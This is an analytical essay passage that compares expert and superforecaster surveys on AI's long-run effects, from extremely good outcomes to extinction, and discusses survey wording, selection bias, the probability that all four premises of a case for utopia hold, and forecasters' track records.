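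The previous round, reported in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), asked what would happen once HLMI existed. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. So researchers thought large changes fairly likely eventually, but most didn't expect them within two years.

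Other forecasts concern the feedback loop itself rather than whether people would like the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an August 2025 survey in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that he saw a 60 per cent chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor before 2029.

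### From extremely good to extremely bad

The surveys that come closest to asking about utopia divide the long-run effect of human-level AI into five outcomes. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent this question to 549 people, including conference participants, members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most cited AI researchers, and 170 replied. They asked about AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,704 researchers a similar question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is a more demanding standard.

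| Long-run effect on humanity | Müller and Bostrom, mean | 2023 survey, mean | 2023 survey, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 28% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 9% | 5% |

The medians add up to only 75 per cent because AI Impacts calculated each one separately. The mean for "extremely good" is more than twice the median, so a minority of very optimistic respondents raised the mean.

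On the 2023 means, "on balance good" is the most probable of the five outcomes, and "extremely good" has a probability below 50 per cent. Together the two reach 52 per cent. The ranking depends on how the survey divided the outcomes. If it had split "on balance good" into two equally probable outcomes, "extremely good" would have come first without anyone changing their views.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though this does not mean they expected utopia. Almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

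The survey's example of "extremely good" was rapid growth in human flourishing, which is much less than a rapture. Growth could be rapid and still leave out many people, stop after a century, or depend on hard political work. The 23 per cent is therefore better read as a high estimate of the probability of a rapture.

It also covers worlds with and without a singularity. Let $s$ be the chance that a singularity follows HLMI, $e_1$ the chance of an extremely good outcome if it does, and $e_0$ the chance if it does not. Then

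$$0.23 = s\,e_1 + (1 - s)\,e_0$$

If $s$ is 0.5, $e_1$ could be anywhere from zero to 46 per cent, depending on how many of the extremely good futures come through a singularity. If $s$ is 0.8, it lies between about 4 and 29 per cent. In both cases, the survey's mean implies that an extremely good outcome after a singularity is less likely than not. With a much smaller $s$, $e_1$ could exceed 50 per cent.

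#### The effect of wording

Some of the answers are inconsistent. In 2023 the mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9 per cent, assuming HLMI would exist. When AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, without that assumption, the mean was 16.2 per cent. Extinction is one of the extremely bad outcomes, so it should not be more probable than all of them combined.

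A third version of the question was about the same disaster, but caused by people's inability to control AI. That is a narrower event, since people could also use AI they control to destroy one another, yet the mean rose again, to 19.4 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent instead of 5. Different respondents saw the two direct questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but a vivid cause seems to make a disaster feel more probable.

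Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its question about extinction. The numbers partly support that objection. AI Impacts asked about extinction in three ways but never asked separately about paradise, and a direct question might have raised the estimate for paradise too.

### Other groups and weaker questions

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June to imagine two versions of 2030. In one, AI is a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The rapid version need not include an intelligence explosion, but it is closer to a singularity than a scenario in which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives at some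 unknown date.

Other surveys sampled very different people. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, including many leaders in AI safety, about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of an audience at Harvard. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 international experts in late 2025. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

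| Who answered | What they judged | Result | How close to a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, rapid progress | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100 | Median 10% | Fairly close |
| The same experts, slow progress | The same event | Median 2% | Not close |
| The same experts, no scenario given | By 2050, AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event | Median 62% | Much weaker |
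| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | No singularity assumed |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI develops unimpeded | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% | No singularity assumed |
| 272 experts | Each of 24 AI risks causes a catastrophe in 2025–2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses | Above 10% for 18 risks | Much weaker |
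| Cybernews respondents | AI's long-term effect on humanity | 48.5% expect good, 9.7% extremely bad | Much weaker |

The last row gives percentages of researchers, not probabilities. If 48.5 per cent of researchers expect a good effect, they don't necessarily give it a 48.5 per cent chance, since all of them could be only slightly more hopeful than fearful.

The median expert's probability that AI would kill a tenth of humanity rose from 2 per cent under slow progress to 10 per cent under rapid progress. This is the most useful comparison because the same panel judged the same event. Forecasters explained that faster progress leaves less time for laws and habits to adapt. The remaining 90 per cent in the rapid scenario could still include many bad outcomes without mass death. For example, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that rapid progress would help turn two more of today's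 eight largest democracies authoritarian by 2040. The panel has so far estimated mainly the dangers of AI, and the institute plans to ask about its benefits next.

A utopia could still follow the large harms in the table. For example, a power grid failure could cause $100 billion of damage in a few days, yet the grid could be working again within a month.

Many of the differences are explained by how people came to take part. Someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to attend a summit on existential risk or a debate about extinction. Selection could also affect the large surveys. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others. If 20 per cent of all researchers gave disaster at least a 10 per cent chance, that group would make up about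 43 per cent of the replies, close to the share in the survey. Nobody knows whether the bias is that large. AI Impacts found that highly cited authors replied less often than others, but that seniority made little difference to the answers.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* reports that only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10 per cent, because people can take precautions against an unlikely disaster and still worry far more about other problems.

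Several current and former employees of AI companies give higher figures, some of which Klainerman (2026) collects in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because each refers to a different period or condition. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews whose makers admit that their sample is not representative.

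### Multiplying the four premises

None of these surveys asked how probable it is that all four premises of the argument for utopia are true. They are that superintelligence could end disease and scarcity, that its power would serve people, that nearly everyone would benefit, and that the resulting life would be good and last. The chance of all four is

$$P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1, 2) \times P(4 \mid 1, 2, 3)$$

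where each term is the chance of a premise given the ones before it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the premises have overall chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 14 per cent, although three of the four are more probable than not.

They are probably not independent. A society careful enough to align its machines may also be better at sharing their output and avoiding permanent mistakes. Imagine an even chance that people handle the arrival of superintelligence carefully or recklessly:

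| Premise | Careful | Reckless | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enough power | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2. Power serves people | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3. Nearly everyone benefits | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4. Life is good and lasts | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All four | 58% | 1% | 30% |

Each premise is as likely overall as before, but the chance that all four are true has doubled to 30 per cent, the average of the two cases. Almost all of that 30 per cent comes from the careful case. If that care took political and moral work, most of these good worlds would not be raptures, because a rapture follows from a singularity without such work.

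If one premise is true, another could also become less likely. Machines powerful enough to end scarcity could mean that their owners no longer need anyone else. Suppose the chance that nearly everyone benefits (the third premise) is 0.4 if the first premise is true, and 0.9 if machines are weaker and still need human helpers. The overall chance of the third premise is still 0.5, but if the other two premises are independent, the chance that all four are true falls from 14 to about 12 per cent.

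If we assume nothing about how the four premises depend on each other, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from zero to 50 per cent. It cannot exceed 50 per cent because that is the probability of the least likely premise. It could be zero because the premises' chances of being false (0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4) add up to more than 1, so at least one premise could be false in every possible world.

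Multiplying probabilities can also mislead people who start with a conclusion. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives three stages has shown strengths that will help in the fourth, so the later chances should have been higher. Yudkowsky has called this error the multiple-stage fallacy. A critic could make either utopia or extinction look almost impossible by dividing each premise into five.

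### Why informed people disagree

Severin Field, who studies AI risk, surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper on why they disagree. Their answers fell into two groups, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they might not be able to control. Yet 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

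Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, which is central to many arguments for such risks, and the least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments might make them worry more, but the finding does not show that ignorance explains their lack of worry, because people who find an idea implausible from the start have little reason to read about it.

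Interviews suggest that researchers' views also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who can see unreleased systems and internal results. But company researchers also chose to work where people expect rapid progress, and their salaries may depend on that expectation.

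Discussion might not bring people who are worried about AI and sceptics much closer together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people from each group spend weeks discussing their differences. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Most people in both groups expected powerful AI this century, so that was not their main disagreement. When they considered the next thousand years and included large losses of wellbeing, the medians were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of the dispute was about how quickly things could go wrong and how much evidence a person should demand before believing in an unprecedented disaster.

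Some disagreement is only about what words mean, so two people could expect the same future and give very different answers. One respondent to the safety leaders' survey put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. Another did not count people as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if nobody like today's humans was left.

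Experts also disagree about narrower questions that have clear answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the panel gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous open problem in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. Experts will probably disagree even more about the future of humanity.

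### The forecasters' records

AI researchers' forecasts have changed between surveys and vary with how the question is asked. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and is 2042 in the newest one, but researchers who estimated when every occupation could be automated gave 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and her colleagues also found in 2023 that people who named a year for a 50 per cent chance put HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

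Superforecasters have better general forecasting records than researchers, but AI progress has surprised them too. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent among AI experts. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction may therefore partly reflect a poor sense of how fast AI would improve, although the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

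People who follow AI closely did better on a set of forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast was close for most of the tests related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes, but good forecasts of test scores are weak evidence for that pessimism. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. These errors matter here because the argument for utopia depends heavily on money and politics.

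Even a published probability can be misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported that the average expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. The institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. Someone certain that progress would be slow could still expect 23 per cent of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

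Track records are little help in judging forecasts of extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would survive to compare the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 5 per cent chance this century and another gives it 25 per cent. If people are still alive in 2100, the result will favour the first forecaster by only 0.95 to 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1.
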